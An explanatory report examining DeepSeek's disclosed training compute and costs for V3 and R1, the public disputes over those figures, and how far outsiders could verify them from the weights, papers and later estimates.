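# DeepSeek's reported training costs for V3 and R1, and what outsiders could verify

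## What did DeepSeek report, and what was disputed?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Its controlling shareholder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). In an accompanying technical report, it put the computing cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had trained on top of V3 and which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. One week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in a day. By then the financial press was widely reporting the cost figure, often attributing it to R1.

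Many people doubted the figure, for quite different reasons. Working out who was right is a problem in compute forensics. Compute forensics means inferring how much computation went into a model, on what hardware and by what procedure, from evidence available after training. DeepSeek is an unusually good test case because it published both the model and a detailed account of how it trained it. However, it did not publish the training data, and no outsider observed the run.

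### What V3 is and how DeepSeek trained it

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts to improve the model's predictions. The trained numbers are called weights. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 with open weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Such downloads usually don't include the training data or the logs of the training run.

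V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, on any one token (a word or a piece of a word). It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing AI uses, each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 such blocks, of which a token passes through eight, plus one block that every token passes through. Arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so a model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would need about eighteen times as much.

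Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, developers show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards the kind of attempt that scored well. V3 had only a little post-training. To make R1, DeepSeek took V3's base model, the version before post-training, and applied far more reinforcement learning. In the core of that process, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model produced 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program checked each answer against a known result or a set of tests.

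Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also matters for the dispute. It is common and often done openly. In its R1 announcement, for example, DeepSeek (2025) released six small models it had distilled from R1. But distillation also lets a developer gain abilities that somebody else paid to create.

Training compute can be measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP of a training run measures how much work the chips did. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (the kind of chip on which nearly all such models train) in use for one hour, and it measures how long the chips were in use. Chips do fewer FLOP per GPU-hour when they wait for data or for each other, as they do for much of any large run. DeepSeek reported GPU-hours, so outsiders had to derive the FLOP, which Epoch AI put at about 3 × 10²⁴ for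 V3's pre-training.

### The cost table

The disputed cost figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to satisfy American export rules.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
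| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is extra training that lets the model handle longer inputs. Pre-training accounts for about 96 percent of the total. DeepSeek also reported that pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At that rate, all of pre-training would take a little under two months.

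DeepSeek calculated its dollar figures by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so they add no information beyond the GPU-hours. At an assumed $4, the same run would have "cost" $11 million. DeepSeek did not pay the calculated sum to anyone, since its researchers wrote of training on their own cluster; the German technology site heise online, in *DeepSeek*, rightly called the rental costs hypothetical. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, gives a market price of about $30,000 for one H100 in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. If an H800 cost about the same, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million, before the buildings, networking or electricity. Because the chips would have remained usable after V3 was finished, a rental price is a reasonable way to estimate one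 run's share of their cost, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek had to spend to be able to do the run.

DeepSeek disclosed the number's limits directly after the table, where its researchers wrote that the costs cover only V3's official training and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see how much it contributes.) This report calls the run that produced the released model the "final run". The table gives only the cost of that run. It leaves out what this report calls "prior compute", which is the compute used for experiments, earlier models, failed runs, and the generation of any training data by other models.

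V3's post-training used reasoning skills that DeepSeek had distilled from models of the R1 series. An early R1-type model must therefore have existed before V3 was complete, even though the released R1 came later and was built on V3's base model. Lambert points out that the reported total excludes the work on that earlier model. The 5,000 GPU-hours in the table's post-training row cover only V3's own post-training, and no row covers the reinforcement learning that produced the released R1.

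### From V3's final run to "R1 cost $6 million"

Specialists noticed the number on the day it came out. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model trained on about the same amount of text, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. He concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, which is fair if "train" means only the final run. In his post, written shortly afterwards, Lambert warned against using the figure as the price of a frontier model. He first wrote that the cited numbers were "not yet true", but after a reader raised DeepSeek's own caveat, he added a note that he had mostly meant the public's reaction to them.

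V3 drew little attention outside these circles. R1 drew much more, partly because DeepSeek announced that it performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and partly because anyone could try it in a free app. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 percent that Monday. The $593 billion loss was the largest in one day for any company on Wall Street, and more than double the previous record, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors worried that if good models were this cheap to make, the world might need fewer chips and data centers.

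Carew and her colleagues correctly attributed the figure of under $6 million to V3, but other reports attributed it to R1. The news reporter Greg McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that the company said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, about 3 to 5 percent of what o1 had reportedly cost. The Windows Central headline *DeepSeek's $6 million R1 cost-efficient model training might be a ruse* made the same mistake. DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when CTV News noted that the January version of the R1 paper had not included one.

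Naming the wrong model made little difference to the dollar figure, because the $294,000 reported for R1 in September came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news article carried by Scientific American. The larger error was to compare the cost of a final training run with everything a company spends to get there. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei objected to the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. His objection still holds, because the billions were what whole companies spent, while training a single model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's". On a like-for-like count, DeepSeek's advantage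 shrinks from a factor of hundreds to about ten or less, and part of that reflects the ordinary yearly fall in training costs.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint in February. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the idea of a system built for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have given only the cost of the final training round. DeepSeek's researchers had written in December that the figure covered only that round.

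### The separate claims

McKenna's article, which is typical of the debate at the time, groups several accusations under the single question of whether DeepSeek's claims were too good to be true. It quotes one person who thought the company had banned chips, another who distrusted Chinese companies' statements in general, and an investor who thought the cost figure left out most of the research and that R1 depended on OpenAI's models. These accusations are independent, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

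The most serious claim against DeepSeek's figures is that V3's final run took many more GPU-hours than the company reported. To test this, an outsider needs the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the speed at which the chips worked. The downloaded weights confirm the parameter count but not the token count, a limit Amodei noted even though he took the $6 million at face value. Outsiders can still check whether the reported figures are consistent. Epoch AI did so and saw no evidence of underreporting, finding the figures if anything high for a model of this design. Consistent figures could still be false, and ruling that out would take records from the run itself or somebody independent with access to the cluster.

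Critics often also make a much milder charge, that the GPU-hours are true but omit most of the spending. Gavin Baker, the investor in McKenna's article, argued that a $6 million run is possible if a laboratory has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on earlier research and has access to much larger clusters. DeepSeek had conceded in its own report that the figure left out some spending, so the only open question is how much. The released weights are almost no help in answering it, because abandoned experiments leave no readable trace in a later model. The evidence has to come from the company's chip purchases, payroll and power bills, or from outside estimates of these, such as the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers. Even a complete inventory would need careful interpretation, because DeepSeek shared its machines with High-Flyer, which also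 used them for trading.

Baker also thought that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. This is the claim that DeepSeek's models gained their capability through distillation from American models. If so, the reported GPU-hours would be unchanged, but they would leave out part of the real cost of V3 and R1, which OpenAI had paid. The best evidence would be DeepSeek's training data, or OpenAI's records of who had collected its models' answers and in what quantity. Resemblance between the models' outputs is weaker evidence, because by 2024 the web held so much text from ChatGPT that any developer who collected web pages would get some of it. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that V3's data included such text, but denied having deliberately added OpenAI's outputs during the last part of pre-training.

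DeepSeek's chips were also disputed. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred it from buying. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Neither offered any evidence, and Wang may have confused different chips. The H100, H800 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and heise online suggested that Wang had heard a total for all three and taken it for H100s. Amodei admitted making the same mistake in his own interviews and corrected it. American officials later alleged that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, but they did not repeat Wang's number. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

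The allegation also confuses the chips DeepSeek owned with the chips it used to train V3. A company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. If V3 had secretly run on H100s, the amount of computation would hardly change, since the H800 does arithmetic at the same speed and differs in its links to other chips. But it would mean that DeepSeek had not told the truth about its hardware and that the export controls had not worked. The useful evidence of what the company owned is in purchase, shipping and customs records. Evidence of which chips trained V3 would have to come from run records, a witness, or some trace that the hardware had left in the weights.

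## Can the reported GPU-hours be checked from the weights and the paper?

Outsiders can check DeepSeek's GPU-hours for consistency, and the figures pass comfortably. They can count the parameters each token uses, estimate from them how much arithmetic pre-training required, and divide by the reported GPU-hours to get the speed at which the chips must have worked. If an H800 can't reach that speed, or if similar runs have never come near it, at least one of the reported numbers is wrong. The calculation covers only pre-training, which took nearly all of the reported hours.

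Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so each token takes about 10.9 times as much arithmetic as in V3. Llama's training took about eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3's for about the same amount of text, a gap that struck Simon Willison. That gap is almost exactly what one would expect from the two designs, provided that both companies got about the same amount of work out of each chip.

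### Counting the parameters

V3 has 61 layers, which process each token one after another, and all but the first three are mixture-of-experts layers. Engineers call the 256 parallel blocks in each of those 58 layers experts. An expert consists of three matrices, or rectangular tables of parameters, each measuring 2,048 by 7,168. DeepSeek published these dimensions in a configuration file alongside the weights, and Epoch AI multiplied them as a sanity check:

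58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653.9 billion parameters

That leaves about 17 billion of the declared 671 billion parameters for the rest of the model, which every token uses. Each token also passes through eight of the 256 experts, so it uses 1/32 of their 653.9 billion parameters, or 20.4 billion. Adding the other 17 billion gives a little over 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek stated.

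DeepSeek could hardly have faked V3's parameter count. The model won't load unless its configuration matches the weights, and anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters.

### From parameters to FLOP

The usual rule for training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model predicts the next token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about another 4 FLOP per parameter. For V3:

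6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule ignores some of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the tokens before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), gives a fuller count and puts training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule. The higher figure raises the total by 13 percent, to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

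The declared 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training come to about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that number gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or about 386 trillion using DeepSeek's fuller count of operations. Zhao and colleagues reported a measured speed of 385 trillion.

### Why the published utilization figures differ

Engineers usually express such a speed as utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the calculations the model strictly needs. People have published figures for V3 from 20 to 44 percent, all describing the same declared run. The figures differ mainly because people divide by different numbers and, to a lesser extent, because they count different operations.

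Most of the spread comes from number formats. An H800's peak is roughly 1,000 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on less precise 8-bit numbers, a format known as FP8. DeepSeek used both formats in training V3, so no single peak applies to the whole run.

| Calculation | FLOP per token | Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6*ND* against the full FP8 peak | 222 billion | about 2,000 | 17% |
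| *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* | 222 billion | 1,700 | 20% |
| Epoch AI | 222 billion | 1,500 | 23% |
| 6*ND* against the 16-bit peak | 222 billion | 989 | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues, necessary attention only | 250 billion | 989 | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues, all attention | about 280 billion | 989 | 44% |

Epoch AI's 23 percent figure incorrectly assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card with a lower peak speed. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that the cluster used the faster SXM version, which mounts directly on the server's board. For that version, Epoch AI's method gives about 17 percent. The correction makes the run look less efficient, which strengthens Epoch AI's argument that the declared hours were not suspiciously low.

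The blog post *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* calculated a utilization of 20 percent after reducing the full FP8 peak by 15 percent, since DeepSeek had reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. The reduction favors DeepSeek, because processing units that aren't available for the model's arithmetic are one of the losses that utilization should measure. The post also doubled its result to about 40 percent to compare it with Meta's 16-bit training of Llama 3.

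The two utilization figures from Zhao and colleagues differ only in how they count attention computation. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of all token pairs need no computation. Some engineers count every pair by convention, which gives a higher utilization for the same run.

The FP8 peak is a strict standard for V3 because only part of the training ran in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the heavy matrix multiplication but kept attention and several other sensitive parts in higher precision. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert likewise expected less than a twofold gain from 8-bit training that covers only part of the model. The 16-bit peak is too lenient because so much of the multiplication ran in the faster FP8 format. To judge whether DeepSeek told the truth, it is safer to compare the speeds themselves,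 343 to 385 trillion FLOP per second, than percentages of either peak.

### Is that speed plausible?

Pre-training V3 in the reported GPU-hours is well within what the chip can do. At the full FP8 peak, it would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many. No real run gets close to the peak, though, so it is more useful to compare V3 with other large runs.

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, reported results from Nvidia's own cluster of H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H800s. On up to 2,304 chips, Llama 3 405B trained at about 54 percent of the 16-bit peak, or roughly 530 trillion FLOP per second per chip. With FP8, it trained at about 43 percent of the FP8 peak, or roughly 850 trillion. Benchmarks run under cleaner conditions than production training, but Patel and Nishball also cite Meta's actual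 pre-training of the model on 16,000 H100s, which reached 41 percent of the 16-bit peak, or about 405 trillion. V3's declared speed is lower than all three, even though DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8.

If V3's chips had run as fast as Nvidia's did on Llama in FP8, pre-training would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's declared total is about two and a half times that, which is why Epoch AI thought the puzzle was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive".

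The likely answer is that mixture-of-experts models spend a lot of time moving data. Llama is a dense model, so every token uses every parameter. V3 instead sends each token to selected experts, and DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. A token therefore had to travel to other chips and back at nearly all of the 58 layers.

Epoch AI estimated how long this would take. At each layer, a token's current state is a list of 7,168 numbers, which take up 2 bytes each in a 16-bit format. Eight experts need a copy. Over 58 layers and 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to:

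2 bytes × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

Epoch AI then assumed that all the data went over InfiniBand, the network between servers, at 50 billion bytes per second for each chip. With 2,048 chips, sending the copies to the experts during prediction would take 11 days and 7 hours. The experts' results also have to travel back, and the backward half of training needs its own exchanges, so communication alone could easily take longer than the roughly 55 days DeepSeek gave for all of pre-training.

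So the naive version of the run would not have fitted into the declared time. The declared time is believable only if DeepSeek found ways to cut or hide the traffic, and its technical report describes several. Each token could go to at most four servers. Each server received one copy over InfiniBand and passed it on to the right chips over NVLink, the connection inside a server, which is about three times as fast. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing copies in 8 bits instead of the 16 that Epoch AI had assumed. Halving both the number of copies and their size cuts the traffic to a quarter, which brings the 11 days down to a little under three.

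The chips still had to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that this would have taken about as long as the computation, so they devised a schedule, DualPipe, under which the chips calculate with one batch of data while sending another. This hid most of the delay but required the 20 processing units per chip reserved for data transfer. Zhao and colleagues' timings show that chips also sat idle for about 2 seconds of a 19.9-second training step, waiting for work from other chips. With losses this large, low utilization is unsurprising.

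DeepSeek published these timings itself, so they can't count as outside confirmation, but engineers elsewhere have since analysed V3's design in detail. A 2026 series of performance analyses, *DeepSeek-V3*, starts from the hardware's theoretical maximum speed and adds real-world corrections step by step. One instalment, *Memory*, finds that the model would fit on 2,048 H800s, though memory is "pretty tight". The industry benchmark MLPerf has also adopted V3 as a large-scale pre-training test, with a submission from Nvidia. Patel and Nishball's benchmarks include a DeepSeek model of about V3's size.

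Timed runs of the same architecture are a much better comparison than Llama, because they include the traffic between experts. With the right chips, an outsider could use one to test DeepSeek's claim of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. But the result would depend heavily on the software. In Patel and Nishball's tests of GPT-3 175B, an older dense model, on 128 H100s, improvements in Nvidia's software during 2024 raised 16-bit utilization from 34 to 54 percent. So a later team could train V3 faster than DeepSeek did even if DeepSeek reported its hours accurately. A rerun also can't show how many tokens DeepSeek put through the model in 2024.

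### How much does the $2 price matter?

The rental price only scales the headline number. Anywhere between $1 and $4 per GPU-hour, the total falls between $2.8 million and $11.2 million.

DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour does not look artificially low. Patel and Nishball assumed $1.42 per hour for an H100 in August 2025, which covers owning and running it but includes no profit for a rental company. At that rate, V3 would have cost about $4 million. This is only a rough guide, because hardware had become somewhat cheaper by then and DeepSeek's costs in China may have been different. But for the final run to have cost $50 million, the hourly rate would have to be about $18, far above either rate, or DeepSeek would have to have used many more hours than it declared.

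Pre-training Llama 3 405B cost $1.95 per million tokens in Patel and Nishball's 16-bit benchmark. At the same $1.42 per GPU-hour, V3's declared hours come to about 26 cents per million tokens. That makes V3 between seven and eight times cheaper per token, but it needs only about a tenth of the arithmetic, so here too DeepSeek's declared run looks a little expensive for its design.

### What a false statement could get away with

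Most of the checks an outsider can make compare one of DeepSeek's statements with another, which limits how much they should reassure anyone. The parameter counts come from the weights, and the chip's peak speed comes from its published specification. DeepSeek supplied the other figures: the number of tokens, the GPU-hours, the cluster size, the chip type and the measured speed.

An even weaker check is to multiply the declared 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens by the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pre-training. The result is exactly the declared total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours, but this only confirms DeepSeek's arithmetic. The exact match suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens rather than adding up hours from a log. That isn't a sign of dishonesty, and little work should be missing from the total, because the researchers wrote that they never had to roll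 the run back to an earlier point.

Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens, twice the reported number, at the same speed. The run would have taken 5.33 million GPU-hours and cost about $10.7 million at $2 per hour. To look more efficient, the company could have published the true number of tokens and halved only the hours, or halved both.

| | Tokens | GPU-hours | Implied speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s |
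|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (in this example) | 29.6 trillion | 5.33 million | 343 |
| DeepSeek halves only the hours | 29.6 trillion | 2.66 million | 685 |
| DeepSeek halves both | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 343 |

Halving only the reported hours would have been risky. The implied speed of 685 trillion FLOP per second is physically possible, but it is close to what Nvidia's cluster reached in FP8 with Llama 3 70B, a dense model with no traffic between experts. Engineers would have asked how a mixture-of-experts model could run that fast. The halved total would also have contradicted DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so the company would have had to falsify that too.

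If DeepSeek had halved both the GPU-hours and the token count it reported, outsiders would have had little way to notice. The implied training speed would still be correct, so every utilization figure in the earlier table would be unchanged. The weights would have the same shape and number of parameters, since training on more text changes the values in the matrices and not their size. The only hint would be a model that performed better than the reported 14.8 trillion tokens should have made it, which is much harder to measure.

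The method is therefore good at ruling out careless or extreme falsehoods. It could also have shown that the declared run was impossible, as many people seem to have believed in January 2025. On that narrower question, Epoch AI's conclusion that underreporting was implausible has held up well.

Later disclosures from DeepSeek add a little support. In May 2025 Zhao and colleagues published a table of timings that included a rate of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. This implies about 180,200 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, almost exactly the figure from December. If that figure was invented, DeepSeek would also have had to invent matching timings, down to tenths of a second. That is harder than changing one cell in a cost table, but a company that knows how its own system behaves could do it. More importantly, DeepSeek could report the speed accurately and still misreport the number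 of tokens, as the example shows.

### The cluster estimate from November 2026

In November 2026, an outside analysis appeared to confirm the size of DeepSeek's cluster. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue mainly looked for traces of hardware in the weights of Chinese models. He also estimated how many chips several training runs had needed, and wrote that the same arithmetic gave 2,000 to 2,500 for V3, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

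The match is weaker evidence than it looks. DePue takes 6 × active parameters × tokens, divides by the chip's speed at 35 percent utilization, and spreads the result over an assumed run length, without using the hardware traces. The token count comes from DeepSeek. The 35 percent may too, since V3's reported hours imply 34.6 percent of the 16-bit peak. If it does, the estimate is circular, because dividing DeepSeek's compute by DeepSeek's speed must give back DeepSeek's GPU-hours. But 35 percent is an ordinary value for a large run, so he could have arrived at it independently.

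The estimate depends just as much on the run length. For the newer models, DePue generally assumed that training lasted two to three months. At 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, a run of that length would put V3 on only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips. DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips requires a run of 44 to 55 days. DeepSeek's declared figures imply 54 days, so the estimate for V3 probably used something close to the disclosed length. Wherever the 35 percent came from, the result is therefore another consistency check that relies on at least one of DeepSeek's statements, and probably two.

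Estimates of this kind are also very sensitive to their assumptions. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, a Russian news report on DePue's findings, gave DePue's estimate for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as about 4,500 chips. Unemployment Labs' own table lists 2,000 to 3,000, with an outer range of 1,000 to 8,000. Antipov also reported that DePue considered the chip counts unreliable because they depend on run length, efficiency and the amount of data. Despite this uncertainty, the estimate for V3 matches to within a few hundred chips, as one would expect if the inputs came from the disclosure. V3 is more useful to DePue as a calibration case because it is one of the few large runs whose developer stated the hours, tokens and number of chips together.

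## Did outside estimates of R1's additional cost hold up?

Epoch AI's estimate of R1's additional cost roughly held up as a dollar figure, but not as an estimate of computation. In January 2025 it put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million. DeepSeek published its first figure eight months later, $294,000. The estimate was within a factor of four only because two errors mostly cancelled. Epoch AI overestimated the amount of computation almost a hundredfold and the speed of the chips about twentyfold.

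Epoch AI's estimate is still a fairer test of how well outsiders can work out training compute than DePue's chip count for V3, because Epoch AI made it before anyone outside DeepSeek knew the actual cost. DePue probably used DeepSeek's disclosed figure to calculate the V3 count.

### How the training loop worked

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, both starting from V3's base model. The first, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. It solved problems well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Some of the examples were cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, so R1's cost should include the cost of training R1-Zero.

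Both models learned by a method called group relative policy optimization. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*, describe how it works. Once a program has scored the model's answers to a question, each one gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

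advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far each update can move the model. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*. It is one reason the method needs a base model as good as V3's.

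An estimate of R1's additional cost has to include both generating answers and training on them. The model must generate every answer in full, one token at a time, before training on any of them can begin.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Ege Erdil, who made the estimate for Epoch AI, turned this loop into a formula:

compute = *N* × *B* × *G* × *L* × *P* × 8 + *N* × (*K* − 1) × *B* × *G* × *L* × *P* × 6

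*N* is the number of rounds of answer-writing, *B* the number of questions in a round, *G* the number of answers to each question, *L* the average length of an answer in tokens, and *P* the number of active parameters. *K* is the number of times the model learns from the same batch of answers.

The formula uses 8 FLOP per active parameter and token instead of the usual 6 because V3's attention mechanism requires an unusual amount of arithmetic, which adds about 2 more when the model generates a token at these answer lengths. Erdil assumed *K* = 1 because DeepSeek had used that value in earlier work, so the second half of the formula dropped out.

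He read two of the remaining inputs off charts in the January preprint, which showed about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The preprint did not state the number of questions or answers per step. Erdil borrowed both from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning, which had used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

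Epoch AI published the result as 6.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that would take about 490,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Erdil then checked the result against two other quantities. In 8,000 rounds of 4,000 tokens, the model has to write 32 million tokens one after another. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, this would take seven to eight days, which seemed reasonable. The answers totaled about 2 trillion tokens, which would have cost $2.2 million at DeepSeek's full price for V3's output and about $600,000 at its discounted price.

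Strictly speaking, the $1 million figure covered only R1-Zero. Erdil thought a cautious estimate would double it to allow for R1's own reinforcement learning. He didn't double it because the batch size he had borrowed might be too large, and he judged his estimate about equally likely to be too high or too low.

### The disclosed hours

DeepSeek gave its figures in Guo and colleagues' supplement, at the same assumed rental price it had used for V3.

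| Stage | Chips × hours | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some accounts give the number of chips as 648, evidently because the multiplication sign was dropped from the supplement's "64*8", which means 64 servers with eight chips each. The reported total of 147,000 GPU-hours matches 512 chips. Running them for 198 and 80 hours takes about 142,000 GPU-hours, and the data adds 5,000. With 648 chips, the total would be about 185,000 GPU-hours, or $370,000.

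The supplement also describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days", although four full days would be 96 hours. The table follows the 80.

### Rerunning the formula

The *Nature* paper supplied the inputs Erdil had lacked. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, and each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Guo and colleagues explain that the model actually wrote 8,192 answers at a time, which the system split into 16 batches of 512 and used for 16 steps. The model learned from each answer only once, so the first half of Erdil's formula still works if every step counts as 512 answers:

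10,400 × 32 × 16 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | Disclosed, or derived from the disclosure | Estimate divided by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Total FLOP, at 4,000 tokens per answer | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 97 |
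| Speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 345 | 17 | 20 |
| GPU-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.8 |
| Cost | $1 million | $202,000 | 5 |

Almost all of the error in the arithmetic comes from the two borrowed numbers. Erdil correctly named the number of questions as his biggest source of uncertainty, but the alternative he considered was 512, and the actual number was 32.

The average answer length is uncertain because the *Nature* paper and the preprint show it only on a graph. An average of 4,000 tokens is probably about right, or somewhat low. The answers in R1's fine-tuning data, most of which came from a later model in the same family, averaged 5,355 tokens. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's estimate of 2 trillion.

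His check against DeepSeek's prices used the same mistaken figure of 2 trillion tokens, so it wasn't the independent support it appeared to be at the time. The disclosed batch sizes imply that R1-Zero generated about 21 billion tokens, for which customers would have paid $23,000 at the full price. DeepSeek's declared cost is almost nine times that.

### Why the chips worked so slowly

The disclosed hours imply that each chip training R1-Zero did about 17 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 1.7 percent of its 16-bit peak, compared with 35 percent in V3's pre-training. If answers averaged 8,000 tokens, utilization would be about 4 percent. Counting the extra passes that the system makes over each finished answer would also raise it somewhat. Even with both adjustments, R1-Zero's chips did far less arithmetic per hour than V3's.

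Erdil had calculated that reinforcement learning would cost as much as pre-training only if utilization fell to about 5 percent, and he dismissed such figures as unrealistic. By his measure, utilization in the disclosed run was about 1.2 percent.

Reinforcement learning runs can be slow because much of the work is generating answers. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of training as "inference heavy" for that reason. In pre-training, the chips can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text already exists. When a model writes an answer, it must produce each token before it can start the next. The chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token, and they do little arithmetic with each fetch unless they are working on many answers at once. R1-Zero's 8,192 answers, spread over 512 chips, came to only 16 per chip, and fewer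 once the short ones had finished.

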